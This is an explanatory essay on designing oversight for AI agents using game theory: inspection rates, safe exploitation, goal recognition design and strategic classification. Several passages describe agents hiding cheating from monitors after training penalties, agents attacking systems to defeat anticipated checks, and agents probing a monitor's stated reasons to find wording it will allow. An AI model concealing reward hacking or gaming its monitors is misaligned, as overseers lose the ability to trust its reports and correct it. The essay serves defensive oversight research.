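*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) tests a defence for a program that plays Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker. Before using a new strategy, the program calculates the most that any opponent could win against it. If that amount is above a limit, here 0.15 chips per hand, the program rejects the strategy and tries a lower *p*. This calculation doesn't use the model of the opponent, so a false model can reduce the program's winnings but can't raise its expected loss above the limit. Against an opponent that first played badly as bait and then played perfectly, the program lost 0.009 chips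 per hand, compared with 1.25 without the limit.

The program was slow to profit from small mistakes spread over many decisions. After 800 hands it had begun to exploit only one of 12 opponents that played this way, and after 5,000 hands it exploited seven. The defence also needs a complete search of the game, which takes milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, but nobody can list every action a language-model agent might take with a company's email.

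### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A stricter rule allows no expected loss over the whole match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes *safe exploitation* as trying to profit from an opponent's weaknesses while guaranteeing at least the value of the game, the average result that perfect play would secure.

In 2015 Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed how a player can limit the harm from a deceptive opponent. The player keeps a running total of how much the opponent has given away through mistakes and never risks more than that total. If the mistakes so far have been worth 3 chips on average, the player can try a strategy that could lose up to 3 chips to a perfect opponent. If the opponent made those mistakes deliberately to set a trap, the player loses no more than the opponent gave away.

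Lucky wins don't count towards the total. A predictor that tosses a coin in matching pennies may be ten rounds ahead, but its opponent has made no mistake, because heads and tails do equally well against a coin toss. The rule therefore never lets that predictor take a risk.

### How much scrutiny to drop

In monitoring, a company exploits its model when it stops scrutinizing an agent that looks safe. In the invoice example, skipping a review saves $5 when the model is right but can lose $10,000 when it is wrong.

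Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule would be very strict here, because a poker player can cover a later loss with chips won from an opponent's mistakes, but a thousand correct payments do nothing to cover a fraudulent one. A patient biased agent would also behave well to gain the monitor's trust. The closest equivalent to poker winnings is the money saved on reviews. A company could set aside an amount it can afford to lose, add $5 for each review it skips, and never let the agent's unreviewed payments exceed the total. This works for payments because their size is known, but not for a leaked customer list, where the size of the loss is unknown.

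A looser standard may be more practical. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that the traditional rule is too strict, because even strategies that don't try to exploit anyone are usually exploitable to some extent. It requires only that adapting to an opponent not make a player more exploitable than before. A company could apply this by reducing an agent's permissions whenever it reduces the agent's scrutiny. For example, it might stop reviewing payments under $100 but also limit how many small payments the agent can make per day.

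Poker is also harsher than most monitoring, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, propose a method for games in which the players' interests partly align. The player states how confident it is in a prediction and how much risk it will tolerate, and the method chooses a strategy that fits both. A company monitoring an agent has to make the same two judgements and should keep them separate, because a long clean record can justify more confidence in the agent without changing how large a loss the company can bear.

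### Random inspections

Game theorists use *inspection games* to work out how often to check someone who might break a rule. Suppose an undetected violation gains the agent 1, being caught costs it 9, and an inspection detects 80% of violations. If the company inspects a share *i* of runs at random, a violation has a 0.8*i* chance of being caught, so its expected value to the agent is:

(1 − 0.8*i*) × 1 − 0.8*i* × 9 = 1 − 8*i*

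This is zero when *i* = 12.5%. If the company inspects more than one run in eight, an agent that weighs gains against penalties does better by following the rules. In general, the break-even rate is *G* / (*d* × (*G* + *L*)), where *G* is the gain, *L* the loss if caught and *d* the detection rate.

The calculation also gives a minimum inspection rate, below which good behaviour shouldn't reduce scrutiny. At $5 per inspection, a rate of 12.5% costs about 63 cents per run. Suppose the agent is either safe whatever happens or the kind that violates whenever it gains by doing so, and each violation loses the company $10,000. Stopping inspections is worthwhile only if the probability of the second kind is below about one in 16,000, and a company will rarely have enough evidence to be that sure.

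The company has to commit to its rate. If the agent never violates, inspections seem like a waste, but if the company stops them, violations pay again. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse this problem for an AI system that solves tasks and an AI auditor that decides when to check it. At equilibrium, each does one thing some of the time and the other the rest of the time. The solver behaves well with this probability:

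(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

With a reward of 10 and the other two amounts at 1, the solver behaves well 9/11 of the time, or 82%. The solver's penalty doesn't appear in the formula. Harsher penalties make the auditor check less often, and the solver still misbehaves 18% of the time.

A company can avoid this outcome by fixing the inspection rate in advance, but it will still be tempted to save money by inspecting less and punishing more. With a penalty of 99 instead of 9, the required rate falls to 1.25%, and with 999 it falls to about 0.13%. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) points out that when a principal can scale up payments like this, there may be no best policy, because inspecting even less often always looks better.

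### Why penalties may not deter

The company doesn't know the agent's gain, and the result is very sensitive to it:

| Assumption | Inspection rate needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 12.5% |
| The violation gains 3 | 31% |
| The violation gains 36 | 100% |
| Concealment cuts the detection rate to 20% | 50% |
| Being caught costs nothing except the lost gain | No rate is enough |

The last row resembles the Hugging Face incident. Gans and Holden (2026) note in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that many of the agents already had the answers. They kept attacking other systems because they expected a check on how they had obtained the answers and wanted to defeat it. The worst punishment they anticipated was disqualification, which meant they could lose at most the credit for the task. An agent that couldn't solve a task honestly would have received no credit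 anyway, so for that agent cheating was never worse than stopping.

Gans and Holden prove that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must be unable to find out in advance whether it will be audited, and the developer must be able to raise the penalty beyond the loss of the reward. If an agent gains more from a violation than it loses by erasing the evidence, no audit rate or penalty deters every type. More auditing can also reduce the share of remaining violations that auditors catch, because agents that still violate put more effort into hiding their violations.

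The second condition is the easiest to meet. The company can make the random draw after the agent has acted, on a system the agent can't reach. It can meet the first by keeping logs on that system too.

All of this assumes that the agent weighs gains against penalties, which language-model agents may not do. Catching a deployed model usually doesn't change its weights, and "a cost of 9" may not correspond to anything that affects its choices. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, and they note that AI agents adjust gradually. The 12.5% calculation therefore fits training better than deployment. Some deployed models may still respond to what they expect a grader to reward, as o3 did in the promise-breaking test, but nobody can directly observe the size of their gains and losses.

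Random inspections are useful even if they deter nobody. In the example, each violation has a 10% chance of being caught, so an agent that violates 22 times has about a 90% chance of being caught at least once. But a single violation has a 90% chance of going undetected, so random inspections are a poor defence against an action that does all its damage at once.

Companies should use random inspections alongside alarms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends this combination so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

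### Making different goals look different

A company can also change the task to make monitoring easier. Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas introduced this idea in 2014 as *goal recognition design*. It changes the environment, which ordinary goal recognition takes as given, so that agents with different goals have to act differently early on.

*Worst-case distinctiveness* is the largest number of steps an agent can take on an efficient route to its goal before an observer can tell which goal it has. A designer tries to lower this number by changing the environment, for example by removing some available actions. In the original version of this method, the changes must not lengthen the shortest route to any goal.

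Suppose a web agent could be repairing a page or copying the customer list. The page's settings and the list are in the same database, and one administrator account opens everything:

| Design | Steps that both goals share | Worst-case distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|
| One account and one database | Log in, open the database | 2 |
| One account, with page settings in a separate database | Log in | 1 |
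| Separate accounts and databases | None | 0 |

Under the first design, opening the customer database reveals nothing about the agent's goal. Under the third, an agent repairing the page has no reason to open it. Suppose that opening it would add five unnecessary steps to the repair. With the plan-comparison formula from earlier and a scale of β = 1, the likelihood of opening the database is about 0.007 if the agent is repairing the page. It is 1 if the agent is copying the list, because the list can't be copied without opening the database. If one agent in a thousand tries to copy the list, seeing an agent open the database raises the probability that it is trying to do so from 0.1% to about 13%. The company can also refuse the repair agent access to the customer account, so that the attempt is visible and does no harm.

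The original method assumes that agents take the most efficient route. Later versions allow a limited number of wasted steps, which makes it easier for an agent to hide its goal but also fits ordinary behaviour better. A company should still expect some agents to try the wrong account while just looking around.

The method can't separate goals that require exactly the same actions. For example, a careful invoice agent and a biased one both have to pay supplier X when an invoice is correct. But the company can require the agent to open the original order and enter the agreed price before the payment tool will work. Neither a biased agent nor the hasty one can then skip the check, and to overpay X, a biased agent has to enter a false price, which another program can compare with the order. This requirement works even if the monitor has guessed the agent's type wrong.

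### Training against the monitor

Training an agent not to repeat bad behaviour that a monitor has found can make the monitor's evidence less reliable. The theory of *strategic classification*, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues set out in 2016, explains why. It covers cases where people know the rule a classifier uses and can change their features, with some effort or expense, to get a better label.

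Suppose a bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 60. A loan is worth $500 to an applicant, and raising the score by one point costs $50 without making the applicant any more likely to repay. Anyone with a true score of 50 or more can then reach 60 without spending more than the loan is worth. The bank can restore the original group of borrowers by raising the threshold to 70, but then honest applicants with true scores below 70 also have to spend money to qualify. The bank would do better to use evidence that is expensive to fake.

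Written reasoning is very easy to change. A model doesn't have to plan the change, because training strengthens whatever outputs earned a reward. If a penalty applies only when the monitor notices cheating, the model gets more reward for cheating without mentioning it than for cheating openly.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the first model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent in its reasoning. The researchers concluded that developers may need to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if this lowers performance.

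Hochberg's own contribution is a simple mathematical model of when a penalty has this effect. A penalty favours concealed cheating over open cheating whenever:

(detection rate for open cheating) − (detection rate for concealed cheating) > cost of concealment

Suppose a task has a reward of 1. Honest work takes effort equivalent to 0.3, cheating takes 0.05 and concealing it takes another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 50% of concealed cheating, and the agent loses the reward if caught. Open cheating then yields 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 on average, and concealed cheating yields 1 − 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.40. Honest work yields 0.70 on a task that the agent knows it can solve, but nothing on an impossible one.

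The penalty therefore restores honest work on tasks the agent is confident about. Once the agent thinks a task has more than a 43% chance of being impossible, concealed cheating has a higher expected reward than trying honestly. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of concealed cheating to deter it on tasks that are certainly impossible. The number of flagged runs still falls, so the developer may think the penalty has worked.

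One alternative is to remove the reward for cheating, for instance by repairing the faulty test that makes it possible. Another is to reward agents for reporting that a task can't be solved. If a report pays 0.50 and the developer checks half of all reports, paying nothing for false ones, the average payoffs are:

| Chance that the task is impossible | Honest work | Concealed cheating | Reporting the task as impossible |
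|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.375 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The reward for reports removes the incentive to cheat on clearly impossible tasks, though concealed cheating still earns the most reward at 50%. Without the checks, agents would also start reporting tasks they could probably have solved. These results come from a simplified learner with invented penalties, so they show when concealment can be advantageous but don't measure how often real training produces it.

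### What developers do now

OpenAI monitors its training runs for misalignment but doesn't use the results as a training signal. According to Hochberg, flagged runs keep their rewards and stay in the training data because OpenAI wants to avoid selecting for concealment. To keep the monitors informative, the company accepts that it will sometimes reward bad behaviour.

OpenAI is also expanding the separate graders that score its models, so that they judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded. Hochberg notes that if these graders lower the reward when they detect misbehaviour, that is the same kind of penalty as in his model. But they also reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which makes cheating less attractive by comparison.

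Even if flags don't affect the rewards, a developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags may be choosing the version that hides its behaviour best. Hochberg suggests keeping an independent monitor that developers don't use for training or for choosing between versions. If the training monitor's flags fall much faster than the independent monitor's, the model may have learned to conceal its cheating. This comparison works only if the developer knows both monitors' error rates and the independent one is better at catching concealed cheating.

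Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, try to use the monitor's findings without penalizing the model. When the monitor detects a hack during training, their method stores what the model learns from it in a separate set of parameters, which the researchers delete afterwards. In their experiments, the method could also prevent hacks that the monitor was unable to detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They have tested it only with small models and simple monitors.

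Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar made three degraded models easier to monitor again, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor.

An agent can also adapt to its monitor during a single run, without any training. Claude Code's monitor gives reasons when it blocks an action, which helps honest agents but could also help a dishonest one find a wording the monitor will allow. The cap on blocked actions also limits how many times an agent can test the monitor before a person sees what the agent has tried.
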